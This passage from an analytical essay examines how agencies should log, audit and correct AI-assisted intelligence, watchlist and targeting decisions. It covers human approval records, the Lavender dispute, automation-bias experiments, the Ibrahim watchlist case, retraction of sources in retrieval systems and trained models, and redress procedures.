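Privacy is a stronger reason to limit how long logs are kept. Run logs contain information about people the system searched for but never flagged, and about relatives, neighbors and people who share a suspect's name. The longer an agency keeps this material, the more likely it is that someone will misuse or steal it. The law may also require deletion, and ICD 206 states that its retention periods don't override limits in statutes or presidential orders. Under the EU court ruling on passenger data, authorities can't keep every passenger's records for five years.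 After the first six months, they can keep a passenger's records only if they have objective evidence that the passenger may pose a risk.

A log could also expose secret sources. One file might bring together an informant's report, the analyst's doubts about it and the names the agency searched for. A foreign spy who copied it would learn what the agency knew and what it was still trying to find out.

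Several measures reduce these risks without destroying the evidence. For the most sensitive sources, the log can hold a pointer and a hash instead of a copy. The system can encrypt each record with its own key, so a thief who obtains one key can read only one record. It should also log everyone who opens a record. None of this fully protects against an insider with broad access, which is a good reason to keep to the schedule for deleting runs that led to no decision.

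The agency can delete a record's content without breaking the hash chain if it keeps the record's hash, so a reviewer can still verify the later records. If the content is short, such as a name, anyone with the hash could recover it by hashing a list of likely names and looking for a match. The software should therefore add a long random value to each record before hashing it, and destroy that value when the content is deleted.

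An office that made a bad decision has an interest in a short retention period, so someone outside the office should approve any early deletion. The log should show who deleted the record, when and under which rule. Otherwise, a reviewer ten years later couldn't tell a lawful deletion from a lost file.

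## Recording what the human approver saw and did

A run log shows what a model received and wrote, but a person still has to approve the result. Suppose a supervisor approves the nomination of the man who traveled in May, and the system stores a name, a time and an electronic signature. An investigator can learn from these whose account approved the entry and whom to question, but not whether the supervisor opened the border record, read only the summary, or approved the entry without reading either.

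A human who approves a target after one second has still made the final decision, which matters more as AI shortens the earlier steps. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Cooper's promise that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, along with his statement that AI tools can turn processes that took hours, "and sometimes even days into seconds".

### What to record about the approver

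Software can save most of these fields automatically. Only the reasons and objections need typing.

| Field | What to store | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Screen as displayed | The text, images and scores in their order on the screen, or the data and software version needed to redraw it | The approver may not have looked at everything visible |
| Sources opened | Each item's identifier and version, and the pages the approver reached | The approver may have read the item earlier or on paper |
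| Time spent | Active time on the case and on each source, with links to earlier sessions | A document can stay open while nobody reads it |
| Changes made | The old and new wording, score or coordinates | No changes may mean a good draft or no review |
| Dissent | Each objection, who raised it and what answer they got, including in chat | Silence may mean agreement or fear |
| Warnings shown | The wording, the time and the data that triggered the warning | People stop noticing warnings that appear on every case |
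| Response to each warning | Who dismissed it or acted on it, and why, in their own words | A stock phrase can fill the box |
| First judgment | The approver's own answer before the system reveals its recommendation, where time allows | Approvers may guess what the system will recommend |

The screen should have its own field because its layout can hide evidence that the system supplied. If a score of 92 appears in large red type and the informant's withdrawn statement is two clicks away, a list of the files "available to the approver" would include the statement, but the stored screen would show that the approver had to go looking for it.

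How long a report was open is more useful for ruling out a careful reading than for proving one. At 240 words a minute, an 800-word report takes more than three minutes to read. An approver who had it open for six seconds didn't read it in that session, but one who had it open for ten minutes may have been doing something else. The links to earlier sessions keep an analyst who studied the file on Monday from being faulted for needing only a moment on Tuesday.

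In a case like Minab, where commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence, investigators would most want the field that gives the reason for overriding a warning. The record should also cover cases where people override the machine when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

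### What officers and the army say about Lavender

The best-known dispute over human review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for processing intelligence on people in Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands of people as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. According to the account summarized by Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they matched, and people with high scores became potential targets. Fortune notes that the report relies on unnamed intelligence officers, whose claims it could not verify.

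The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the report. In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The IDF (2024) describes the procedure in a longer account, last updated on October 19, 2026. A trained analyst identifies the target and must not rely on Lavender alone. An authorized intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm.

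| Question | Officers' testimony | The army's account |
|---|---|---|
| How many people did Lavender mark? | As many as 37,000 at one point | No number; being in the database does not make someone a confirmed target |
| How often was it wrong? | In about 10 percent of cases | No error rate; the army says it regularly updates and verifies the data |
| How long did review take? | "20 seconds" per target, by one officer's account of his or her usual practice | No times; analysts must examine each target independently |
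| Did reviewers have to check the evidence? | Early in the war, they did not have to examine the raw intelligence thoroughly | Lavender can't be the sole basis for identifying a target |

The Longreads (2024) extract from Abraham's report gives the 20-second figure and adds that the officer used the time to check that the target was male. At that speed, reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours, or one working week for five people. If 10 percent were wrongly marked, that would be 3,700 people. Both calculations go beyond the testimony, because one officer's habit may not have been typical and a place on the list did not always lead to a strike.

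The 10 percent figure presumably describes the people on the list, or a sample of them. It can't be a false-alarm rate for the whole population, because wrongly flagging a tenth of Gaza's roughly two million people would have put about 200,000 names on the list.

The army mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers broke the rules, or if a 20-second check counted as an independent examination. The accounts do conflict on one point. The army told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", but later reporting in the NZ Herald describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool whose percentage score predicts how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group.

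Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect" and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They base this on a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, so both accounts rest on journalism. An approval log could largely settle the question by showing how long each case was open and which sources the officer viewed. No such log is public, and it's unclear whether the army kept one.

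### What has emerged since 2024

Most of the new evidence is also testimony. The film *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, premiered in Venice in September 2026. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that it draws on testimony from 24 anonymous members of Israel's military and intelligence services and on earlier investigations. Its makers introduced it in Abraham and Szor (2026), *‘NAZA’*. Abraham also wrote the 2024 report, so the film and the report are not fully independent, and some of the 24 may have spoken to him for both.

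O'Donoghue (2026), in *The Real “NAZA”*, accuses the film of selective editing and unsubstantiated allegations. She writes for HonestReporting, a group that campaigns against what it sees as anti-Israel bias in the media. Israeli condemnation began before almost anyone had seen the film, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*. Neither the film's critics nor its supporters have produced records of how individual approvals took place.

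Documents are scarcer. Human Rights Watch (2024) based part of its analysis of Israel's digital tools on data about Gaza residents that someone had posted online, apparently by mistake. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes the most important leak, which came from a classified military intelligence database. In May 2025 the database listed 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it marked about 8,900 of them as certainly or probably dead. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then, so about 83 percent of the dead were not on the army's list of dead militants.

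The army's first reply did not dispute these figures. Three weeks later, the army called them incorrect but did not provide the correct ones.

The leaked database is separate from Lavender and can't show how often Lavender was wrong. A high civilian share could come from misidentified targets, from attacks on correctly identified militants at home with their families, or from fighting that had nothing to do with Lavender. The 83 percent is also uncertain because the database leaves out fighters the army could not name and the ministry's count probably misses many deaths.

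Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that when an army produces targets by the thousand, a human signature on each strike reveals little about who is being killed, why, or on what scale. His article is openly polemical, but this argument doesn't depend on his view of the war. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, draws on legal theory to raise a similar concern that even lawful strikes can add up to far more destruction once software removes the practical limit on finding targets. The record should therefore show totals as well as individual approvals, including how many targets each person approved per day and how many civilian deaths the planners expected altogether.

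### The watchlist as a second test

The US watchlist raises the same question, with better numbers and less urgency. Staff review about 1,200 records a day, but that total doesn't show how long they spend on each one. One person could finish them in 6 hours and 40 minutes at 20 seconds each, while at 20 minutes each they would take 50 people a full eight-hour day.

In 2022 agencies submitted 244,400 nominations. The government accepted 79,700 additions and rejected 7,400 nominations. The other 157,300 were presumably mostly changes and removals. The government therefore rejected 3 percent of all nominations, or 8.5 percent of the additions it decided on if every rejection was of an addition.

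A low rejection rate alone proves neither careful nominations nor careless review, because it combines two unknowns. Leaving aside sound nominations that reviewers reject by mistake:

rejection rate = share of nominations that are flawed × share of flawed nominations that reviewers catch

| | Careful agencies, careful review | Careless agencies, careless review |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed nominations | 3% | 30% |
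| Share of these that reviewers catch | 100% | 10% |
| Rejection rate | 3% | 3% |
| Flawed nominations approved, out of 244,400 | 0 | about 66,000 |

A low rejection rate can also mean that reviewers catch problems before a formal decision. If they send a weak nomination back with questions and the agency fixes or withdraws it, it may never be recorded as a rejection. The log should include these returns.

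To separate the two unknowns, the agency can plant test nominations with known flaws among the real ones and remove them before they reach the watchlist. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 test nominations. If they catch real flaws at the same rate and all 7,400 rejections were right, there were about 12,300 flawed nominations in 2022, and about 4,900 got through. With only 100 test cases, the number that got through could be anywhere from about 3,300 to 7,300 by chance alone, but even that range is far more informative than the rejection rate.

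### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* links it to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) draws on the reporting about Israel to dispute the assumption that targeting software assists human judgment without influencing it. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The newest military experiments found more aversion than bias, though they tested rather different things.

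*Black Box Warfare*, published in July 2026, is the larger study. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information eliminated the gap. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanatory features also led participants to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully.

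Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. One is that officers could trust software less than they trust a human analyst and still miss its mistakes, such as a recommendation that names the wrong man. An experiment also can't fully reproduce the anger, fatigue and long queue of targets in a war, so the result doesn't refute the testimony about Lavender.

Kahn and colleagues, whose paper appeared in May 2026, did test wrong advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young members of the public from nine countries who had attended university. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then offered a recommendation, sometimes a wrong one, and the participant could change the answer. The main results for AI advice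 come from the easier trials, in which participants could check the answer themselves:

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all counted trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, among trials with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was correct, share of all counted trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the better guide to an approver's risk of following wrong advice, because it excludes trials where the advice was right and that error was impossible.

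The third row is hard to interpret. The paper describes it as algorithm aversion and says that the analysis covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the analysis counts 516 trials, and the cadets had only about 520 easier trials with AI advice in total, so it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer may have been counted as rejecting good advice.

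The cadets may have done better because of their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the study can't establish this. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were also better at the task in practice rounds. The experiment didn't test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. A description of the system's reliability can therefore sway an approver, so the log should store the description shown on the screen and whether it was true.

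Simulation work for the Australian Army Research Centre suggests that people making lethal decisions may give an AI tool's data no weight. If so, a record that the information was on the screen doesn't show that it affected the decision. Comparing the approver's first and final judgments would help, though a match could also mean that the approver considered the advice and rejected it.

### Whether logging improves review

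None of these experiments tested whether people review more carefully when a system logs what they do, but it is reasonable to think they would. Reviewers have a reason to open a source if they know an investigator can see that they didn't, and having to explain why they dismissed a warning makes them think about it at least briefly.

The same incentives can produce box-ticking. If the rules require an approver to open five sources, people in a hurry will open them without reading them. The Israeli army's casualty counts show how using a number to judge success can distort that number. +972 Magazine reports that the commander of Unit 8200, a signals intelligence unit, circulated a daily "war dashboard" that presented the number of militants killed as a sign of success. Itzhak Brik, a retired general and former military ombudsman, said that officers "lied about how many they killed" because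 a higher number counted as success.

The army's later method of counting militants killed was better. In late 2024, its Southern Command estimated the number at around 17,000, without a list of names. Several months later, the intelligence database listed only about 8,900 certain and probable deaths, with each certain death linked to a specific piece of intelligence. The database total may be an undercount, but the comparison suggests that requiring a source for each entry is safer than rewarding a high total. By the same reasoning, an agency shouldn't reward approvers for speed, minutes logged or the number of files they open.

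Staff may also see the log as surveillance, with some justification. A manager could use it to rank analysts by speed or to find out who keeps objecting. Analysts might then stop writing down their doubts, and the log would lose some of its most valuable content. Managers should therefore see only team totals. Anyone opening an individual's log should have to state a reason, such as reviewing a particular decision. Investigators will still need analysts' names after a serious error.

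An agency can find out which effect it is getting:

| Measure | If review is improving | If staff are ticking boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | The share rises | The share stays flat while logged time and opened sources rise |
| Time per case | Difficult cases take longer | Times bunch just above any required minimum |
| Reasons for dismissing warnings | They mention facts of the case | The same phrases recur |
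| Changes to drafts | They correct unsupported claims | They mostly correct spelling and format |
| Sound cases rejected | The share stays low | The share rises as staff reject cases to look careful |

The first and last measures are the most important, because the others can improve even if decisions don't. A fair test would introduce the logging in a random half of the teams and give both halves the same planted cases. To detect a rise in the share of flawed cases caught from 60 to 75 percent, the agency would need about 150 such cases in each half, and more if only a few people review them all. The planted flaws should vary in difficulty and be rare enough that staff don't learn to spot the tests.

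Nobody should plant false entries in a live target list, where a mistake in removing one could kill people. For strikes, the agency can instead plant them in exercises on a replica of the targeting system, with real time limits and a realistic number of targets. It should then compare the review times and sources opened in the exercises with those in the operational log, since officers may be more careful when they know they're being tested.

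## Correcting every copy when a source or judgment proves wrong

An approver can read every source, make a sound decision, and find out a year later that an informant made the story up. By then the watchlist entry has gone out to airlines, consulates and border posts, and other analysts may have summarized or cited the informant's report. Correcting the original entry or report leaves all of these copies unchanged.

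*Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (Alsup, 2014) is one of the best public records of what happens to a watchlist error after someone notices it, because it sets out detailed findings after a five-day trial. The case, which involved no AI, concerned Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect who was a doctoral student at Stanford University in 2004.

### A form filled in backward

In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, nominated Ibrahim for several watchlists. The form required agents to mark the lists on which a person should *not* appear, but Kelley marked the ones he wanted her on: the Selectee List, the State Department's lookout list for visa and passport officers, and the lists that go to Canada and Australia. His answers kept her off all four and put her on the No Fly List and in a border inspection database.

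On January 2, 2005, Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She had asked for a wheelchair because she was recovering from surgery. Airline staff called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. At about the same time, the screening center decided that she didn't belong on the No Fly List and removed her. She flew the next day.

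The government fixed the most harmful entry quickly, but Kelley learned of his mistake only in September 2013, when lawyers questioned him under oath. A correction should also go to the person who made the error, because an agent who misreads a form once may have misread it for other people too. The judge mentioned no check of Kelley's other nominations in the findings.

According to the findings, Ibrahim "remained" on the Selectee List and the State Department's list after January 2, although the form had kept her off both. The findings don't explain this discrepancy. Perhaps somebody worked out what Kelley had meant and added her.

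### A visa revoked with nothing to check

Ibrahim's case was also in a stack of pending visa revocations at the State Department. The day after her arrest, an official there wrote to a colleague that these cases came from FBI entries with "virtually no derogatory information". The official saw "no practical way" to learn why the FBI was investigating each person, other than calling every case agent, and agents didn't call back promptly, if at all. The office decided to treat the opening of an investigation as sufficient indication that the person might be ineligible for a visa.

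It revoked Ibrahim's visa on January 31. In February an official told the US embassy in Kuala Lumpur that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", and guessed that she would probably qualify for a new visa. Ibrahim found out in March, when she tried to fly back to the United States to see a professor who was very ill.

The visa office revoked her visa because the FBI had opened an investigation, not because of Kelley's error on the form, although Alsup counted the revocation among the "suspicious adverse effects" that followed the error. Kelley had meant to put her on the visa officers' list anyway. If he had filled in the form correctly, she would probably have boarded her flight in January after extra screening and still have lost her visa.

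The visa office had no link back to the FBI's evidence, and keeping files for longer would not have helped. The State Department keeps the files that explain its lookout entries until the person has turned 90 and has not applied for a visa in ten years, but a file may record only that another agency had opened a case.

### On and off the list

| Date | What happened | Reason in the trial record |
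|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | Off the Selectee List, but onto the Canadian and Australian lists | None |
| September 18, 2006 | Off the Terrorist Watchlist | She did not meet the reasonable suspicion standard |
| March 2, 2007 | Back on the watchlist | None |
| May 30, 2007 | Off again | None |
| October 20, 2009 | Back on, with exports to the State Department and border officers | A secret exception to the standard; the details are state secrets |
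| December 14, 2009 | New visa refused | Classified information |

In February 2006 a government agent asked for Ibrahim's removal from every watchlist system, because the case was closed and there was "no nexus to terrorism". The removal took 220 days. Less than six months later she was back on the list. The relisting may have come from new information or from an old copy of the original entry. A one-line record of the reason and source would have shown which.

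The 2009 listing is a separate matter from the form error. At trial the government conceded that Ibrahim was not a threat, and the screening center had determined that she did not meet the reasonable suspicion standard, but she stayed on the list under the exception. Alsup read the classified information behind the visa refusals and found that it was different from Kelley's nomination and would justify the refusals if accurate. Just Security's *A Terrorist Watchlist Error Revealed*, by an expert witness for Ibrahim, cautions that the latest refusal is not clearly traceable to the original listing.

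The law allows the government to refuse a visa on terrorism grounds to someone it considers harmless. Alsup pointed out that the law has nine categories of ineligibility and that some, such as the one covering spouses and children, go beyond whether the applicant is a threat. The order doesn't reveal which category applied to her. Whichever it was, correcting the 2004 form would not by itself have undone a decision that rested on other evidence.

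### What the court ordered

Alsup compared derogatory information in the government's linked databases to "a bad credit report that will never go away". A correction in the central databases, he noted, would not automatically have removed bad data that they had already exported. He gave the government until April 15, 2014, three months after the judgment, to do the following:

- search its watchlists and records, including ten lists and databases that he named
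- remove every reference to the 2004 designations, or add a correction "in the same paragraph"
- file sworn declarations describing the steps taken for each watchlist
- tell Ibrahim that she had been off the No Fly List since 2005, which part of the law barred her visa, and that she could apply for a waiver

Judge Alsup did not order the government to issue Ibrahim a visa or take her off the watchlist. In a later order in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland et al*, Alsup (2014) noted that neither side had appealed and that her lawyers had not complained about compliance.

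Tracing one error through ten systems apparently took no more than three months, but nobody had to do it until after eight years of litigation. Most corrections don't get that attention. When the screening center reviewed the No Fly List in 2006 and early 2007, it decided to cut the list from 71,872 records to 34,230. Each of the more than 37,000 removals had to reach every system that held a copy. A Justice Department audit from the same period examined 105 records and found that 38 percent had errors or inconsistencies that the center's own quality checks had missed.

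Even a fast correction can come too late. Ibrahim's elder daughter, a US citizen, was due to testify at the trial in December 2013. Border officials had matched her to a watchlist record in a category meant for deciding whether foreigners may enter. Within six minutes they noticed that she appeared to be a citizen, but the airline still received an email headed "POSSIBLE NO BOARD REQUEST". The government corrected her record the next day, but she had already missed her flight, and she never testified.

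### Links in both directions

The visa official in 2005 needed a link from the revocation back to the FBI's evidence. The officials who took Ibrahim off the No Fly List needed the opposite, a list of every system that had received the bad entry and every decision that relied on it. The requirement for a decision record follows from these two gaps. *Each decision must point back to its sources, and each source must point forward to every decision, export and AI summary that used it.*

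Within one database, the links in a run log already work in both directions. But the informant's report, the nomination and the visa file usually belong to different agencies, so the owner of the report can't see who has used it.

A system that uses another agency's report should therefore register the use with that agency at the time. Registration could reveal which people the receiving agency is interested in, so the entry can consist of a random number and an address for notices. Only the receiving agency knows which file the number stands for. If the issuing agency retracts the report, it sends a notice to every registered address.

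Registration will miss printouts, retyped sentences and anything an analyst mentioned in a briefing. As a fallback, the owner can send a general notice to everyone who received the report, but this is much weaker. An analyst who finds an old report in a search may never see a warning sent separately. In 2002 the CIA and a foreign intelligence service judged that an Iraqi informant who had described mobile biological weapons laboratories was a fabricator, and recommended a notice saying so. The US intelligence estimate on Iraq that October still used his reporting.

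### One retracted report, followed forward

Suppose an informant reports that a man trained with explosives at an armed group's camp in May. A language model writes two summaries. Summary 1 uses only the informant's report, and summary 2 combines it with a record of the man crossing the border that month. An analyst cites both summaries in a nomination, along with a bank record of a payment from the man to the group. The screening center accepts the nomination and exports the man's name to the No Fly List, the State Department's lookout list and a border officers' list. A year later the informant admits that he invented the training.

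The agency that owns the report marks it as retracted, with the date, the reason and the part affected. Software then follows the links forward to the items that used the report. Someone reassesses each item without the retracted support. If an item changes, the search continues to whatever used that item; otherwise, that branch ends.

| Item | Remaining support | Result | Who must confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
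| Summary 1 | None | Withdrawn | The office that produced it |
| Summary 2 | Border record | Rewritten to mention only the trip | The same office |
| Claim: he traveled in May | Border record | Survives | The nominating analyst, after reading the border record |
| Claim: he trained with explosives | None | Falls | The nominating analyst |
| Claim: he paid the group | Bank record | Survives | The nominating analyst |
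| Judgment: he is capable of a violent attack | None | Falls | The nominating agency and the screening center |
| Judgment: reasonable suspicion | Payment and trip | Probably survives, but needs a new decision | The screening center |
| No Fly List | None, because the criteria for violence are no longer met | Name removed | The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers |
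| State Department's list | Reasonable suspicion | Name stays if the new decision upholds it | The State Department |
| Border officers' list | Reasonable suspicion | Name stays if the new decision upholds it | Customs and Border Protection |

Agencies that keep the name still have to reconsider decisions based on the error. If a consular officer refused the man a visa because of the supposed training, the officer has to reconsider the refusal. A link from the export to the decisions that followed would show which ones to reconsider.

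Withdrawing one summary and overlooking the other can leave most of the damage in place. Suppose the man's chance of belonging to the group was 5 percent at the start, that the informant's report had a likelihood ratio of 5, and that the payment had one of 20. Suppose also that the analyst mistook the two summaries for independent reports:

| What the analyst counts | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
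| Both summaries and the payment | 1/19 × 5 × 5 × 20 = 500/19 | about 96% |
| One summary and the payment | 1/19 × 5 × 20 = 100/19 | about 84% |
| The payment alone | 1/19 × 20 = 20/19 | about 51% |

After the retraction, the likelihood ratio for the training story goes back to 1, and the correct figure is 51 percent. It should not be any lower, because an invented story about training is not evidence that the man never trained.

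#### Confirming that the change took place

Sending a correction notice does not ensure that every copy is corrected. Ibrahim's trial record shows that the screening center took her off the main watchlist in 2006, but not whether she came off every list that drew on it. Each office that holds a copy should confirm what it changed and when, and someone from another office should then search that list for the name. The screening center should keep a public count of unconfirmed corrections, which would reveal nothing about the people concerned.

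Deadlines for corrections also matter. In March 2025, GAO recommended that NCTC set time frames for changing or removing TIDE records of US persons nominated to the watchlist, and monitor whether it meets them. Both recommendations were still open that August, as were 21 of the report's other 22 recommendations.

Some fixes leave the underlying record unchanged. If the screening center tells Customs and Border Protection that it has mistaken a traveler for someone on the watchlist, the agency creates an override so that officers don't stop the traveler again. TSA keeps a separate Cleared List for such people. These exceptions are sensible when only the match was wrong, but they are a poor way to handle a wrong watchlist entry, because the traveler would need one from every agency that uses the list.

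#### Whether removal should be automatic

When someone retracts a report, the software should immediately flag each affected decision and give a named official a short deadline to decide again. Automatically deleting every dependent entry would be faster, but retractions can also be wrong. An informant may take back a true story under threat, or a hostile intelligence service may discredit one report to clear its agents from the watchlist.

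For a planned strike, the software should put the target on hold immediately, because planners can lift a mistaken hold but can't reverse a strike.

### Retracted material in AI systems

With a retrieval system, a retracted report can remain in several more places. The first is the index, which stores the report as separate passages, so a warning at the top of the original won't appear with each one. Alsup's phrase "in the same paragraph" is a good specification here. The retraction has to be attached to every passage, and searches should exclude those passages by default.

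Adding a separate correction notice to the index isn't enough. The sentence "the claim that he trained with explosives was false" closely resembles the original claim, so a search may find either one. A model that receives both may write that reports conflict, even though no valid report of the training remains.

The agency should keep the retracted text, because a reviewer will need it to understand the earlier decision. It can archive the old version of the index for reviewers and exclude it from searches used in new work. In a hash-chained log, the retraction is a new record that points to the old one, so the history stays intact.

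Stored summaries are harder to find because they use different words and have their own dates. A summary may even be dated after the retraction if the program worked from a saved copy of the passages. Engineers can't reliably find these summaries by searching for the informant's phrases, but they can find them through the run log. They also have to clear saved answers to common questions and any notes that an AI agent keeps between sessions.

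An analyst can repair a summary by rerunning the model without the retracted report. The new text may also differ in other places, so the analyst should compare the two versions and check each change. If only one sentence depended on the report, deleting that sentence is safer.

Trained models are the hardest copies to correct. If an agency has trained a language model further on its own reports, engineers can't simply delete the informant's report from it. They can retrain the model from a version that predates the report, which is expensive. They can also try to remove the report's contents from the existing model, but it is difficult to show that nothing is left. Even if explosives training doesn't come up when a tester asks about the man, a differently worded question might still bring it out.

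The easiest solution is to keep reports about individuals out of the training data. An agency can train its models on style, vocabulary and procedures, and keep those reports in the index, where it can remove them. The rule that a claim needs a retrievable source also limits the harm, because a claim that a model learned from a retracted report will have no valid passage to support it.

Corrections also have to reach models that score behavior. If the NSA had later retracted one of the intelligence reports behind SKYNET's extra training examples, the detector would already have learned from a mislabeled phone, which could have affected every other phone's score. Correcting the error would have meant retraining the detector, rescoring everyone, and reviewing each person whose score crossed the threshold in either direction.

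### Mitigating information

Retraction removes evidence against a person. *Mitigating information* is evidence in the person's favor, such as a work record showing that the man in the example was at his job on most days in May. If that record is five times as likely to exist for a non-member as for a member, its likelihood ratio is 1/5, and the probability falls from 51 to about 17 percent:

20/19 × 1/5 = 4/19, which is a probability of 4/23

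US agencies have begun to put something like this in watchlist records. In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that oversees counterterrorism programs, recommended that the agencies assess whether "substantive mitigating information" makes the watchlist more accurate. The Board gave almost no details because the agencies considered them too sensitive to publish. Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* infers that the term means information suggesting that someone is not a threat, and argues that including it could make nominators and reviewers more careful. This effect is plausible, but nobody has published a test of it.

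The board also confirmed that the government prioritizes collecting new terrorism information over reviewing what it already has. That is understandable for an agency that fears missing an attack, but it means that mitigating information will often be found only by chance. The record should therefore make such information easy to add at any time and forward it along the same links as a retraction.

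Mitigating information should stay in the record after a person leaves the list. Just Security warns that the government can put people back on the No Fly List on much the same basis as before. In Ibrahim's case, an official considering relisting her in 2007 needed to see the 2006 finding of "no nexus to terrorism". Deleting all trace of a wrong entry also deletes the reason not to repeat it, though it may seem kinder to the person. It is better to remove the name from every exported list and keep a record of the removal, with its reason and evidence, where any future nominator has to open it.

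Mitigating entries need sources and dates as much as derogatory ones do. "Case closed" is strong mitigating evidence if agents interviewed the subject, checked his travel and found an innocent explanation, but it is hardly evidence at all if the only agent on the case transferred to another office.

### The quality-assurance bill, H.R. 4971

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Terrorist Watchlist Data Accuracy and Transparency Act* (2025), would write some of this into law for one department. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the Homeland Security Committee, introduced it on August 15, 2025, as H.R. 4971. It covers only nominations by the Department of Homeland Security, which would have to:

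- check before submitting an initial nomination whether all the information in it is "free from error", and include the result
- audit all its nominations of US persons every year
- run a program of random audits covering all its nominations
- notify the screening center and NCTC within 24 hours of finding an error or a person who no longer meets the criteria
- consult the FBI or NCTC if they haven't made a requested correction within 30 days
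- report the number of referrals and resulting changes to Congress every year

According to *H.R. 4971*, a fact sheet from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, the department already has good practices and referred several hundred identities for correction or further evaluation in a single year. The bill is meant to stop a future administration from dropping those practices. The sponsors also expect more mistakes now that the government has designated drug cartels as terrorist groups.

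The 24-hour and 30-day limits are the most useful part because they set deadlines for corrections. But the bill would not have helped Ibrahim, whom the FBI nominated. Its requirements also extend only to the screening center and NCTC, so nobody has to find the exported copies, visa decisions or AI summaries that relied on the bad entry. After 30 days, the department can ask for an explanation but can't compel a change. "Free from error" is too broad to audit unless somebody defines it, for instance as each claim matching a source the auditor has opened. The new section 210H is also listed as 210G in the bill's table of contents.

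As of June 2026, tracking pages from Congress Docket and wtfvote.us showed no action on the bill beyond its referral to the Subcommittee on Counterterrorism and Intelligence on August 18, 2025. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The department and the FBI could adopt the same deadlines without a new law.

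## Using the record in redress, court and investigation

*Redress*, the procedure for challenging a watchlist entry or its effects, depends heavily on who may see the decision record and how much of it they see. A person on a watchlist may know something that would clear him, such as where he was working in May, but he can offer it only if he knows that the agencies suspect him because of a trip that month.

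### Who may see what

| Person | What they can usually see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Their No Fly status, the criterion and perhaps a short summary, if they are a US person whom an airline turned away; otherwise usually nothing | Submit evidence or sue |
| Lawyer with a security clearance | The same as the client | Argue from the summary |
| Judge | The file that the government submits, including secret parts | Uphold a No Fly order, change it or set it aside |
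| Inspector general | The files of one department | Investigate and recommend, but not remove anyone |
| Member of Congress | Rarely an individual file | Forward a complaint; committees can demand reports |
| Strike investigator | Video, target files, messages and witnesses | Report to the commander who ordered the inquiry |

A lawyer with a security clearance can see classified information only if the agency that holds it agrees that the lawyer needs to know it. People who file a freedom of information request typically learn nothing about their watchlist status. According to GAO, the screening center handles an inquiry from a member of Congress on someone's behalf like any other redress case.

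If TSA refuses someone a credential for a transportation job, it may send a letter summarizing the derogatory information, though the letter won't confirm that the person is on the watchlist. A passenger who is searched before every flight gets no such summary.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can examine classified files, but President Trump dismissed most of its members in January 2025. It had one member left by April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Trump also dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

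### The three stages of redress

Travelers apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which TSA runs. The program covers only travel problems, so it can't help someone whose bank has closed an account. Fahmi Moharam, an American with family in Yemen, went through all three stages after an airline refused to fly him home from Saudi Arabia in October 2017. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, recounts his case in *Moharam v. Transportation Security Administration* (2025).

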